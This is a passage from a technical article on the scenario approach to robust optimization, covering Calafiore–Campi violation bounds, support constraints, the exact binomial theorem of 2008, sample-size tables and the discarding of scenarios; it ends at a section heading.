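# The scenario approach to robust optimization: guarantees from sampled constraints and sampled utility functions

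## Uncertain constraints and the idea of enforcing only a sample

The scenario approach is a method for making decisions when the constraints depend on something uncertain, such as the weather, a market or a patient's response to treatment. The user collects a finite sample of the uncertain quantity's possible values, enforces the constraints only for those values, and solves the resulting problem with ordinary optimization software. Theorems bound how often the solution will violate the constraints for values outside the sample. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi, control engineers in Turin and Brescia, developed the foundations of the method in the early 2000s. Researchers have since applied it to controller design, portfolio selection, prediction and power systems.

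### Robust and chance-constrained programs

Let x be the decision, a list of numbers such as the amounts to invest in several assets. Let δ be the uncertain parameter, such as next year's returns on those assets, and Δ the set of values it can take. The decision has a known cost c(x) and must satisfy a constraint f(x, δ) ≤ 0, for instance that the loss stays within a limit. One function f is enough even for several constraints, because they all hold exactly when the largest of their left-hand sides is at most zero.

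Optimizing for a best guess of δ can produce a solution that often violates the constraints. In *Decision making in an uncertain environment*, Campi and Calafiore added independent normal noise with variance 0.5 to every constraint coefficient of a linear program with five variables and ten constraints. The solution computed for zero noise had an objective value of −5.39 (lower is better), but it violated at least one constraint in about 97% of roughly six million simulated cases.

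Robust optimization goes to the other extreme and protects against everything. The robust program is:

minimize c(x) subject to f(x, δ) ≤ 0 for every δ in Δ.

The robust version of the noisy linear program has no solution. Normal noise has no upper limit, so for any nonzero x some noise matrix breaks the constraints, and x = 0 fails because several right-hand sides are negative.

Even when a robust solution exists, a very small part of Δ can determine it. Calafiore and Campi (2005) gave an extreme example in *Uncertain convex programs*. The problem is to minimize a single number x, with δ uniform on [0, 1]. If δ is at most one-millionth, x must be at least 1,000,000; for every other δ, x need only be at least 0. The robust optimum is therefore 1,000,000, but x can be 0 if a failure probability slightly above one in a million is acceptable.

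The chance-constrained program, which goes back to work by Charnes and Cooper in 1959, builds in that tolerance. It puts a probability distribution P on Δ and allows the constraint to fail with probability at most ε:

minimize c(x) subject to P{δ : f(x, δ) > 0} ≤ ε.

ε limits only the probability that the constraint fails, so whether it is wise to accept that risk depends on how severe the failures could be.

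Both programs are hard to solve. The robust program usually has infinitely many constraints, and efficient exact methods exist only when δ enters f in a simple way. The chance-constrained program does not require x to satisfy every constraint, but checking a single x means evaluating an integral over all the components of δ. The set of acceptable decisions can also consist of separate pieces. Suppose the constraint is x ≤ 0 with probability 0.05, x ≥ 1 with probability 0.05, and absent otherwise. At ε = 0.05, any x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1 is acceptable, but any x between 0 and 1 fails with probability 0.10. A solver would have to search both pieces, and a problem in many dimensions may have a great many. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) points out that chance constraints also assume that P is known exactly.

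### The scenario program and its two probabilities

The scenario program replaces Δ with a sample. The user draws N values δ₁, …, δ_N independently from P and solves:

minimize c(x) subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Each sampled value, together with the constraint it imposes, is called a scenario. Because the program has finitely many constraints, standard software can solve it when f is convex in x. For the noisy linear program, Campi and Calafiore sampled 6,690 noise matrices and obtained an objective of −3.28. This is worse than the best-guess solution's −5.39, but the new solution failed in about 0.09% of cases in the same simulated test. In the one-in-a-million example, a scenario program with 1,000 samples returns x = 0 unless a sample lands in the sliver, which happens in about one run in a thousand.

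*On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) places the scenario method between two older ones, robust optimization and chance-constrained optimization. The scenario minimum is never higher than the robust minimum, because the scenario problem has fewer constraints. With high probability, the scenario minimum is higher than that of a suitable chance-constrained program.

Four quantities describe what the user gets. The violation probability V(x) is the probability that x breaks the constraint of a newly drawn scenario:

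V(x) = P{δ : f(x, δ) > 0}.

The violation level ε is the largest V(x) the user will accept. The number of decision variables is d. The remaining quantity, the confidence parameter β, is needed because the scenario solution x* depends on the sample. A different sample gives a different x* and so a different V(x*), which makes V(x*) itself a random number. No finite N can rule out a hopeless sample; as Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, observe, one could draw the same constraint N times. The guarantees therefore take this form:

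the probability, over the draw of the N scenarios, that V(x*) > ε is at most β.

So ε concerns the next δ after the decision is fixed, and β concerns the chance of having drawn a bad sample in the first place. A simulation by Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach*, illustrates the difference. It predicted the severity of a disease from a medical measurement by fitting a straight line with the narrowest band of constant width that contained all 100 sampled patients. V is then the probability that a new patient falls outside the band. Across 1,000 simulated samples from a known distribution, V was computed exactly each time and varied, but never exceeded 0.11. The exact probability of exceeding 0.11 was 0.00077, or about one sample in 1,300. A real user has only one sample and cannot tell whether its V exceeds 0.11.

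The two numbers can be combined into a single bound. Over the sample and the next δ together, the probability of a failure is at most ε + β. But a controller or a prediction rule is usually computed once and then used many times, and this bound averages over all the samples that might have been drawn. A bad sample could therefore still give a solution that fails with probability greater than ε each time it is used. Keeping β separate and making it tiny ensures that such a sample is very unlikely.

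### Turning a worst case into a constraint

Many problems ask for the best worst case and have no separate constraint. Suppose u(x, δ) is the utility of decision x when the uncertain parameter is δ, and the aim is to maximize the minimum of u over all δ. An extra variable t, the level variable, brings this into the standard form:

maximize t subject to u(x, δ) ≥ t for every δ in Δ.

For a fixed x, the largest t that satisfies these constraints is the lowest utility x can produce, so choosing x and t together solves the original problem. The scenario version keeps only the N sampled constraints, and its optimal t, the guaranteed level, is the lowest utility the decision attains over the scenarios. V is the probability that a new δ gives a utility below t. The parameter δ can describe the physical world, or it can identify one of several utility functions that a decision maker might hold.

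The level variable counts towards d, so d was 4 in a least-squares problem with three unknowns in *Average and Worst-Case Techniques in Convex Optimization with Stochastic Uncertainty*. Calafiore and Dabbene minimized the largest error over 386 scenarios, a sample size chosen for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001. A large simulation estimated the violation probability at 0.0051, about a twentieth of the certified level, partly because the early sample-size formula they used required more scenarios than necessary.

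### Convexity and independence

A set is convex if every blend of two of its members also belongs to it. If the constraint is convex and two portfolios each keep the loss within the limit for given returns, any mixture of them does too. For the max-min problem, u must instead be concave in x, meaning that the utility of a blend of two decisions is at least the same blend of their utilities. Convexity makes the scenario program tractable, because a solution that cannot be improved nearby is the best overall. It also limits how many of the sampled constraints can determine the solution, which is why a finite sample can support conclusions about unseen cases. f may depend on δ in any way, with no such condition.

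Independent sampling means that no draw influences another. The draws must also come from the same distribution P that will produce the δ's when the decision is used. For example, a hundred readings from one patient are not equivalent to one reading from each of a hundred patients. The theory assumes nothing else about P. *Scen-Opt* (2026), which presents a software toolbox for scenario programs, also requires the data to be independent and identically distributed but allows their distribution to be unknown.

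### A worked example: the largest of N draws

Suppose the scenarios are numbers from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and the task is to find the smallest x that covers future draws, in the sense that δ ≤ x. Here d = 1. The robust solution is x = 1, which covers everything. The chance-constrained solution for ε = 0.05 is x = 0.95. The scenario program is:

minimize x subject to δᵢ ≤ x for i = 1, …, N,

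and its solution x* is the largest of the N draws.

A new draw exceeds x with probability 1 − x, so V(x*) = 1 − x*. This is greater than ε exactly when x* is less than 1 − ε. Since x* is the largest draw, that happens only if all N draws fall below 1 − ε. Each does so with probability 1 − ε, and the draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

probability that V(x*) > ε = (1 − ε)^N.

To keep this at or below β, N must be at least ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶ that is 13.816 / 0.0513 = 269.3, so 270 draws suffice. Other choices give:

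| ε | N for β = 10⁻³ | N for β = 10⁻⁶ | N for β = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 66 | 132 | 219 |
| 0.05 | 135 | 270 | 449 |
| 0.01 | 688 | 1,375 | 2,292 |

N depends on β, the chance of a bad sample, through its logarithm. Reducing β from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles N, whereas reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies N by about five. For this reason, users often set β to 10⁻⁶ or less and then treat the guarantee as practically certain.

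The certified 5% is also far above the violation probability for a typical sample. The largest of 270 uniform draws averages 270/271, so V(x*) averages about 0.37%. The bound is higher because it also protects against the rare sample in which every draw is low.

The same result holds for any continuous distribution, not just the uniform one. V(x*) exceeds ε exactly when all N draws miss the top ε of the probability, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. Someone who knew the distribution could compute the 95% point without sampling, but the scenario solution's guarantee does not require knowing the distribution. In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, Campi and Garatti proved a general bound for d variables that reduces to (1 − ε)^N when d = 1.

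### Generated scenarios and observed scenarios

Scenarios can come from a model. An engineer who has a probability distribution for the disturbances acting on a machine can simulate as many scenarios as the solver can handle. The literature that *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) builds on treats each scenario as a whole path of disturbances over the planning period. With a model, the user fixes ε and β and then computes N. The guarantee is about the model's distribution, and it applies to the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate.

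Scenarios can also be records of what happened, such as past patients, past demand or past returns. P then need not be specified, as long as it exists and the records are independent draws from it. The number of available records fixes N, so ε is calculated from N and β. With 100 observations and β = 10⁻⁶, using the largest observation in the one-dimensional problem gives ε = 1 − β^(1/N), or about 0.13. Whether the records are independent also becomes an empirical question. For example, a stock's prices on successive days are dependent, but its logarithmic returns are independent under the standard Black–Scholes model. Campi, Carè and Garatti recommend making such transformations before applying the theory.

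Not needing a separate test set matters a great deal when working with observed data. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (2026) makes it a defining requirement that the certificate rest on the same scenarios that produced the decision.

Calafiore and Campi note that P can express the relative importance the user attaches to different values of δ instead of their frequency. A violation probability of 0.05 then means that the failing cases carry 5% of the assigned weight, and it doesn't predict how often they will occur. Under either interpretation, P is used both to generate the sample and to measure V, so changing P changes both the decision and the meaning of its certificate.

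### Support constraints

A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal changes the solution. In the one-dimensional example, the only support constraint is the largest of the 270 draws. The other 269 could all be removed without changing the answer.

An example with more variables is finding the smallest disk that contains a set of points in the plane. This is a scenario program with d = 3, since the disk has two coordinates for its centre and one for its radius. Most points lie well inside the disk and have no effect on it. Typically, either three points on the rim or two points at opposite ends of a diameter determine the disk. Removing one of these points makes the disk shrink or shift.

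A point can lie on the rim of the smallest disk without being a support constraint. If four points form a square, the smallest disk containing them has all four on its rim. Removing any one corner leaves two opposite corners, which still fix the same disk. All four constraints are therefore active, meaning they hold with equality, but none is a support constraint. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) draws this distinction and makes the mild assumption that coincidences like the square have probability zero. Under this assumption, the support constraints alone determine the solution.

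A convex scenario program with d variables has at most d support constraints, however large N is. Campi and Calafiore prove this by contradiction, for a linear objective to be minimized and a unique solution x*. Suppose there were more than d support constraints. Removing any one of them would allow a better solution than x*. Take the flat slice of decisions whose objective value is slightly below that of x*, close enough that all of these better solutions lie beyond it. The line segment from each better solution to x* crosses the slice, and by convexity the crossing point satisfies every constraint except possibly the one removed. Any d of the sampled constraints leave out at least one support constraint, and the crossing point for that support constraint satisfies all d. The slice has d − 1 dimensions, and Helly's theorem states that if every d sets in a finite family of convex sets in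 d − 1 dimensions share a point, then all of them do. Some point on the slice would therefore satisfy every constraint with a lower objective value than x*, contradicting the optimality of x*.

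## From the first sample bounds to the exact one, 2003 to 2008

### Sampling constraints before the scenario approach

The idea of solving a problem with only some of its constraints predates the scenario approach. One method is to enforce the constraint at the points of a regular grid over Δ, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities. The noise matrix in Campi and Calafiore's linear program has 50 entries, so even a grid with two values per entry would have 2⁵⁰ points, or about 10¹⁵.

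In papers from 1993 and 1997, Trick and Zin used heuristics to generate constraints as needed, and solved linear programs with thousands of variables and millions of constraints. Clarkson's 1995 Las Vegas algorithm samples constraints repeatedly until it has identified the ones that determine the optimum. It returns the exact solution, but its expected running time grows with the total number of constraints, so it is impractical when that number is extremely large.

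A sample size that does not depend on the total came from de Farias and Van Roy (2004), in *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*. Dynamic programming computes good policies for systems that move randomly between states. Its central object is the cost-to-go function, which gives the expected future cost from each state. A network of ten queues that each hold up to 99 customers has 10²⁰ states, so no computer could store this function. De Farias and Van Roy approximated it by a weighted sum of d chosen functions and found the weights with a linear program. The program has only d variables but one constraint for every combination of a state and an action available there, and they sampled these constraints at random. They proved that if

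N ≥ (4/ε) (d ln(12/ε) + ln(2/β)),

then with probability at least 1 − β, every set of weights that satisfies the N sampled constraints violates at most a fraction ε of all the constraints, as weighted by the sampling distribution. For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵, that is 5,361 constraints, whether the full program has a million or 10²⁰.

The proof uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a learning-theory measure of how finely a family of sets can separate points. De Farias and Van Roy also give a geometric reason. Rescaling a linear constraint does not change which decisions violate it, so each constraint corresponds to a point on a sphere whose dimension depends only on d. A large enough random sample contains a constraint close to almost every other one.

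Satisfying nearly all the constraints does not guarantee a nearly optimal objective value. In a general linear program, dropping a single constraint can move the optimum by any amount. De Farias and Van Roy could bound the loss for their own problem, but only if the user samples from a distribution that depends on the optimal policy, which the user is trying to find. They acknowledge this as a major weakness.

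### The average violation probability

Calafiore and Campi independently developed a similar scheme in an article accepted in November 2003 and published in 2005. They bounded the violation probability of only the solution the solver returns, instead of every decision that satisfies the sampled constraints. This narrower aim let them treat all convex constraints, including families with infinite VC dimension, and led to a short proof based on the fact that there are at most d support constraints.

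Suppose the user draws N + 1 scenarios, sets aside scenario k, and solves the scenario program with the other N. Let v_k be 1 if the solution violates the constraint of scenario k and 0 otherwise. Scenario k had no influence on this solution, so it acts as a fresh draw, and the probability that v_k = 1 is the average violation probability of a solution based on N scenarios, written E[V(x*)]. The draws are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference, so the same holds for every k. The average of the N + 1 values v_k therefore has expectation E[V(x*)].

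Now fix the N + 1 draws and count how many of the v_k can equal 1. If the solution found without scenario k breaks its constraint, adding that constraint must change the solution. Scenario k is then a support constraint of the program with all N + 1 scenarios, and that program has at most d support constraints. At most d of the v_k can equal 1, whatever the draws, so

E[V(x*)] ≤ d / (N + 1).

For the largest of 270 uniform draws, the right-hand side is 1/271, which is the exact average.

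A guarantee for a single sample needs more than an average. Calafiore and Campi obtained one from Markov's inequality, which states that a nonnegative random quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its average divided by ε. The probability that V(x*) > ε is therefore at most d/(ε(N + 1)), and the user can keep it below β by choosing

N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1.

They tested this on a linear program with two variables, simple enough to compute the robust solution exactly as well. With ε = β = 0.01, the formula gives 19,999 scenarios. The scenario program's optimal value was −1.5594, nearly the same as the robust program's −1.5590.

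The drawback is that N grows in proportion to 1/β. In the one-variable problem with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 19,999,999 draws, although 270 are enough. Markov's inequality uses only the average of V, so the bound must also hold when V is usually zero and occasionally just above ε. De Farias and Van Roy compared the two results and found that which sample size is smaller depends on β. They added that known techniques for boosting confidence could, roughly, replace the factor 1/β with its logarithm.

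### A bound that falls exponentially

Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The scenario approach to robust control design*, replaced the average with a bound that falls exponentially in N:

probability that V(x*) > ε ≤ C(N, d) (1 − ε)^(N−d),

where C(N, d) is the number of ways to choose d scenarios out of N.

Campi and Calafiore prove it by counting. Removing a constraint that is not a support constraint leaves the solution unchanged, and in any sample such constraints can be removed one at a time until only d scenarios remain. Every sample therefore contains d scenarios that alone produce x*.

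Suppose the solution for one possible set, say the first d scenarios, has a violation probability above ε. It can be the solution of the whole program only if it also satisfies the other N − d constraints. It satisfies each of them with probability less than 1 − ε, and the draws are independent, so it satisfies them all with probability less than (1 − ε)^(N−d). There are C(N, d) possible sets, and the probability that at least one of them gives the whole program a bad solution is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

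The inequality has no simple solution for N, but the following explicit value is always large enough:

N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2d + (2d/ε) ln(2/ε).

β now enters only through a logarithm. Calafiore and Dabbene trace this formula to a conference paper of 2004, and it is the source of the 386 scenarios in their least-squares problem and of the 6,690 noise matrices in the noisy linear program. For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁴ it gives 12,459.

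Much of this sample size is unnecessary. The count treats every set of d scenarios as if its solution had a violation probability just above ε. A solution based on so few scenarios usually has a far higher violation probability, so it is much less likely to satisfy the remaining N − d constraints. Removing the excess requires knowing the distribution of V for a solution based on exactly d scenarios.

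### The exact theorem of 2008

Campi and Garatti found that distribution in 2008. Their theorem states that for every convex scenario program with d variables,

probability that V(x*) > ε ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For d = 1 it has a single term, (1 − ε)^N, the value derived earlier for the largest of N draws.

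The inequality becomes an equality for fully supported problems. A problem is fully supported if, whenever there are at least d scenarios, the scenario program has exactly d support constraints with probability 1. Therefore, no smaller bound that depends only on N, d and ε can hold for all convex problems.

An example with d = 2 is the shortest interval that contains N numbers drawn from a continuous distribution. The two variables are the midpoint and the half-width, and the support constraints are always the smallest and the largest number. The probability that more than ε of the distribution lies outside the interval is exactly

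(1 − ε)^N + N ε (1 − ε)^(N−1).

With ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, this requires 326 draws, compared with 270 when only the upper end matters.

### The proof for fully supported problems

Let F(α) be the probability that a solution based on exactly d scenarios has V ≤ α. Campi and Garatti first show that F(α) = α^d for every fully supported problem, regardless of its constraints or the distribution P.

For any m ≥ d, samples of m scenarios can be classified by which d of the scenarios are the support constraints. This gives C(m, d) classes. With probability 1, a sample belongs to exactly one class, so the class probabilities add up to 1. Since the draws are exchangeable, all the classes have the same probability.

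To find it, consider the class in which the first d scenarios are the support constraints. A sample is in this class exactly when the solution of the first d scenarios satisfies the other m − d constraints:

- If the first d are the support constraints, removing all the others leaves the solution unchanged. That solution satisfies every constraint in the sample, including those removed.
- If the solution of the first d satisfies the others, adding them does not change it, so none of them is a support constraint. Since the problem has d support constraints, they must be the first d.

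If the solution of the first d scenarios has violation probability α, it satisfies m − d further independent draws with probability (1 − α)^(m−d). Averaging over the possible values of α gives the probability of one class, and multiplying by the number of classes gives

C(m, d) ∫₀¹ (1 − α)^(m−d) dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ d.

This equation, called the moment equation, holds for infinitely many values of m, each of which fixes the average of a different power of 1 − V. Because V lies between 0 and 1, these averages determine its whole distribution, so only one F can satisfy the equation for all these m. Substituting F(α) = α^d and integrating by parts shows that this F does.

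The shortest interval provides a check. With two uniform draws on [0, 1], N = d = 2, and the interval between them misses at most α of the distribution when they lie at least 1 − α apart. If the draws are the coordinates of a point in the unit square, this happens in two corner triangles, each with area α²/2, so its probability is α².

The result also implies that a solution based on only d scenarios is poor. With d = 10, the chance that its violation probability is 50% or less is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

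The last step returns to N scenarios. The same classification applies, but the integral now includes only values of α above ε:

probability that V(x*) > ε = C(N, d) ∫ from ε to 1 of (1 − α)^(N−d) d α^(d−1) dα.

Here d α^(d−1) is the density of F. Integrating by parts repeatedly gives the terms of the theorem's sum one at a time.

### The Beta distribution of V

The function inside that integral, multiplied by C(N, d), is the density of the Beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1. For a fully supported problem, V(x*) has exactly this distribution. The d-th smallest of N uniform random numbers has it too, which explains the coin tosses, because the d-th smallest number exceeds ε exactly when fewer than d of the N numbers fall below ε.

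The mean of this distribution is d/(N + 1), so the 2005 bound on the average is exact for fully supported problems. The sample sizes derived from that bound were larger than necessary only because the derivation used Markov's inequality.

Two fully supported problems with the same N and d have the same distribution of V, even if one concerns portfolios and the other aircraft. The distribution P affects the decision and its objective value, but not the probability that V exceeds a given level.

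### Problems with fewer support constraints

Many convex problems have fewer than d support constraints for some samples, usually because fewer than d constraints are active at the solution. For example, with two variables, the lowest point of a region with a curved boundary may lie on the boundary of only one constraint. The samples then can't all be classified by which d constraints are the support constraints, so the counting argument fails.

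Campi and Garatti restore it by replacing the solution x* with the largest ball around x* that lies inside all but at most d − 1 of the sampled constraints. If d constraints are active at x*, the ball has radius zero and is just x* itself.

The ball violates a new constraint if any point in the ball does. Since the ball contains x*, it violates every constraint that x* violates, so its violation probability is at least V(x*). Suppose that, with probability 1, exactly d constraints determine the ball, meaning that removing any one of them changes it. Then the earlier proof applies to balls with almost no changes, and the ball's violation probability has the exact Beta distribution. Since V(x*) is never larger than the ball's violation probability, it exceeds ε with at most the same probability.

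Some problems do not meet even this condition, because their constraints line up so that several touch the ball at once. Campi and Garatti handle these problems by shifting every constraint by a small random amount, which they call heating. Such coincidences then have probability zero, because the positions at which a shifted constraint would exactly touch a given ball form the boundary of a convex set, and such a boundary has no volume. The bound therefore holds for the heated problem. As the shifts shrink to zero, the heated solutions converge to the original one, and any sample that gives a bad original solution also gives bad heated solutions once the shifts are small enough, so the original problem satisfies the same bound.

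The theorem assumes that every scenario program has a unique solution and a feasible region with an interior. If several decisions are optimal, the user can take the one closest to the origin without changing the bound. If some samples leave the program without a solution because the objective can improve without limit, the bound applies to the probability that a solution exists and has V > ε. The theorem also assumes that the user keeps every sampled constraint, whereas *Random Convex Programs* (Calafiore, 2010) allows some to be removed.

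### The strip and the disk

Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem with 1,650 points drawn in the plane from an unknown density. The task is to find the strip with the smallest vertical width that contains all of them. If the i-th point has horizontal coordinate uᵢ and vertical coordinate yᵢ, the program is:

minimize x₁ subject to |yᵢ − (x₂uᵢ + x₃)| ≤ x₁ for i = 1, …, 1,650.

Here x₂ and x₃ are the slope and height of the strip's centre line and x₁ is half its vertical width, so d = 3. Three points determine the strip, two on one edge and one on the opposite edge, horizontally between them. Removing any of the three lets the strip tilt or shift and become narrower. The problem is therefore fully supported, and the theorem gives an exact probability.

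The violation probability is the share of the distribution outside the strip. For ε = 0.01 the three terms are:

| i | C(1650, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(1650−i) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 8.72 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 9.83 × 10⁻⁶ |

The strip thus contains at least 99% of the distribution with probability about 1 − 10⁻⁵, and on average it misses 3/1,651 of it, or 0.18%. The 2006 bound gives no information here, because its upper limit on the probability of failure is 48.4, which is greater than 1.

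The band fitted to 100 patients in the earlier simulation was constructed in the same way. With N = 100, d = 3 and ε = 0.11, the formula gives the 0.00077 reported there.

Now suppose we want the smallest disk that contains the 1,650 points. This program also has three variables, so the theorem again guarantees at least 99% coverage with confidence at least 1 − 10⁻⁵. But the disk problem is not fully supported, because there is a positive probability that two points at opposite ends of a diameter determine the disk. So the calculated confidence is a lower bound for the disk, whereas it is exact for the strip.

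How much better the disk does depends on how often two points determine it, which depends on the unknown density. The 2008 theorem does not use the number of support constraints in the sample at hand, which bounds from 2016 onwards take into account.

### Old and new sample sizes

To use the theorem, the user fixes ε and β and searches for the smallest N that brings the sum down to β. Campi and Garatti compared the results with those of the 2006 bound for d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁵:

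| ε | N from the 2006 bound | N from the 2008 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 579 | 285 |
| 0.05 | 1,344 | 581 |
| 0.025 | 3,035 | 1,171 |
| 0.01 | 8,675 | 2,942 |
| 0.005 | 18,943 | 5,895 |
| 0.0025 | 41,008 | 11,799 |
| 0.001 | 112,686 | 29,513 |

The reduction in sample size grows from a factor of 2.0 at ε = 0.1 to 3.8 at ε = 0.001. The new sample sizes are almost exactly proportional to 1/ε. The old ones grow faster as ε decreases, because the factor C(N, d) increases with N and more samples are needed to offset it. At ε = 0.05 and N = 581, where the theorem gives β = 10⁻⁵, the 2006 expression is still about 200 million.

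Existing applications also need fewer samples, with no change to the problem or the guarantee. The noisy linear program, with d = 5, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, needs 1,475 noise matrices instead of 6,690. The least-squares problem needs 126 scenarios instead of 386.

### An explicit sample size

A formula for N is often more convenient than a search. Campi and colleagues give the following one, which they credit to Calafiore:

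N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + d).

It follows from a standard inequality for coin tosses, the Chernoff bound. If the expected number of heads Nε is at least d, the probability of getting d heads or fewer is at most exp(−(Nε − d)²/(2Nε)). This is no greater than β when

(Nε − d)² ≥ 2Nε ln(1/β).

Expanding the square, dropping the positive term d² and dividing by Nε leaves Nε ≥ 2d + 2 ln(1/β), which is the formula.

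Campi and colleagues used it to design a compensator, a device that cancels the effect of a measured disturbance on a system whose coefficients are uncertain. The compensator has two adjustable coefficients, chosen to minimize the largest variance of the output. With the level variable, d = 3. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives 5,206 scenarios, and the scenario solution kept the variance at or below 1.16 for all of them. Solving the exact inequality gives 2,901, so the explicit formula requires somewhat less than twice as many scenarios as necessary.

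The sample sizes for d = 10 and ε = 0.05 show how much each result improved on the others, and how each responds to a much smaller β:

| Basis for the sample size | N for β = 10⁻⁵ | N for β = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation and Markov's inequality (2005) | 19,999,999 | about 2 × 10¹² |
| De Farias and Van Roy's VC bound (2004) | 5,361 | 6,283 |
| Explicit formula for the 2006 bound | 1,957 | 2,417 |
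| 2006 bound, solved numerically | 1,344 | 1,603 |
| Explicit formula for the 2008 theorem | 861 | 1,322 |
| 2008 theorem, solved numerically | 581 | 875 |

The VC bound gives a stronger guarantee because it applies to every decision that satisfies the sampled constraints, but it holds only for linear constraints. The other results hold for all convex constraints but apply only to the optimal solution.

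### Why a tiny β is cheap and a tiny ε is not

Under the 2008 theorem, making β 100,000 times smaller raises N by about half, from 581 to 875. Making ε ten times smaller, from 0.05 to 0.005, raises N from 581 to 5,895.

Making β very small takes relatively few extra scenarios, because a bad solution goes undetected only if every further scenario fails to expose it. If a solution's violation probability is above ε, each further scenario has a chance greater than ε of exposing the fault. Each draw therefore multiplies the chance that the fault survives by less than 1 − ε, and 1/ε draws reduce it by a factor of at least about 2.7. As a result, reducing β by a factor of ten takes a roughly constant number of additional scenarios, about 60 at ε = 0.05 and d = 10. Campi and colleagues suggest setting β to 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰.

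Such repetition does not help with ε. A sample of a few hundred draws will probably not include an event with probability 0.001, and the solver then cannot protect against that event, however the bound is calculated.

The required sample size also grows with the number of variables, d, because each variable can allow one more scenario to determine the solution. At ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, it is 1,146 for d = 1, about 1,650 for d = 3 and 2,942 for d = 10. It does not depend on the number of components in δ, which is the main advantage over a grid.

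The exact distribution also sets a lower limit on the sample size any formula can give. In a fully supported problem, the average of V is d/(N + 1), which exceeds ε unless N is at least d/ε − 1. For d = 10 and ε = 0.001, that minimum is 9,999 scenarios. Certifying the same ε with β = 10⁻⁵ takes 29,513, about three times as many.

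## Discarding scenarios for a better objective, 2008 to 2023

### Why enforcing every scenario becomes too cautious

The bounds described so far assume that the user enforces every sampled constraint, which makes the solution more cautious as the sample grows. In a fully supported problem, the violation probability averages d/(N + 1), so it falls towards zero as N grows and the solution approaches the robust one. A user who has 100,000 records and would accept failures in 5% of cases gets a solution that fails far less often than that, but with a worse objective value than necessary.

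Using fewer scenarios is a poor remedy, because V then varies widely from sample to sample. *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2010) illustrates this with the problem of finding the smallest x that is at least as large as every draw from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. With ε = 0.2, the chance-constrained optimum is x = 0.8. If 15 draws are all enforced, V exceeds 0.2 with probability 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. But V averages only 1/16, so x averages 0.94, well above the optimum.

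Now suppose the user takes 552 draws and discards the 93 largest. V exceeds 0.2 with the same probability as before, but it averages 94/553, or 17%, and x averages 0.83. The larger sample reduces the standard deviation of V from 0.059 to 0.016, so V can average close to ε without being more likely to exceed it.

Discarding scenarios thus lets the user choose a large N to make V predictable and choose k to set roughly where V lies. In a max-min problem, discarding raises the guaranteed level, which is then the lowest utility over the scenarios kept.

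### The theorem for discarded constraints

Suppose the user samples N scenarios, discards k of them by some rule, and solves the program with the other N − k. Campi and Garatti's theorem, which appeared in print in 2011, states that

probability that V(x*) > ε ≤ C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, k + d − 1.

For k = 0, the factor in front of the sum is 1 and the sum is the same as in the 2008 theorem. Each discarded scenario adds a term to the sum, just as an extra decision variable would, and also increases the factor.

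Like the 2008 theorem, it holds for every distribution P and every convex problem whose scenario programs each have a unique solution. Any rule can be used to choose the k scenarios, including a search through all the data for those whose removal most improves the objective, but the final solution must violate every discarded constraint.

The proof begins with a fixed set of k scenarios, say the first k, and the solution based on the other N − k. The first k had no influence on that solution, so they act as fresh draws. If the solution has violation probability v, it violates all k of them with probability v^k. This quantity increases with v, so it has its largest average when v is distributed as in a fully supported problem. The probability that this set of k leads to a bad solution that violates all k discarded constraints is therefore at most

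∫ from ε to 1 of v^k × d C(N − k, d) v^(d−1) (1 − v)^(N−k−d) dv.

The rule could discard any of C(N, k) sets. Multiplying the integral by C(N, k) and integrating by parts gives the theorem's bound. The bound holds however the rule chooses, because the calculation covers every set it might discard.

The factor v^k also explains why the solution must violate the discarded constraints. Without this factor, the calculation would add up C(N, k) probabilities that are each too large, and the total would usually be far above 1. The requirement rules out discarding irrelevant constraints, which would not improve the objective anyway. Campi and Garatti suggest having the rule check whether the solution satisfies any discarded constraint and, if it does, go on to discard others.

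### What the binomial factor counts

In a fully supported problem, exactly C(k + d − 1, k) solutions violate k of the sampled constraints and are optimal for the rest. This number is the factor in the theorem.

Finding the shortest interval that contains N − k of N numbers, a problem with d = 2, shows why the factor matters. A rule can drop j numbers from the lower end and k − j from the upper end, which gives k + 1 candidate intervals, so the number of candidates equals the factor C(k + 1, k). If the user fixes j in advance, the probability that V exceeds ε is exactly the theorem's sum, without the factor. But a rule that looks at the data first can pick the candidate with the highest violation probability. When the numbers are drawn uniformly, choosing the shortest interval does this, because that interval also covers the least probability.

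The number of candidates grows quickly with d. For k = 20 it is 1 when d = 1, 21 when d = 2 and about 10 million when d = 10. This growth increases ε much less than proportionally, since the sum falls exponentially as ε increases.

### A regression with up to 90 points discarded

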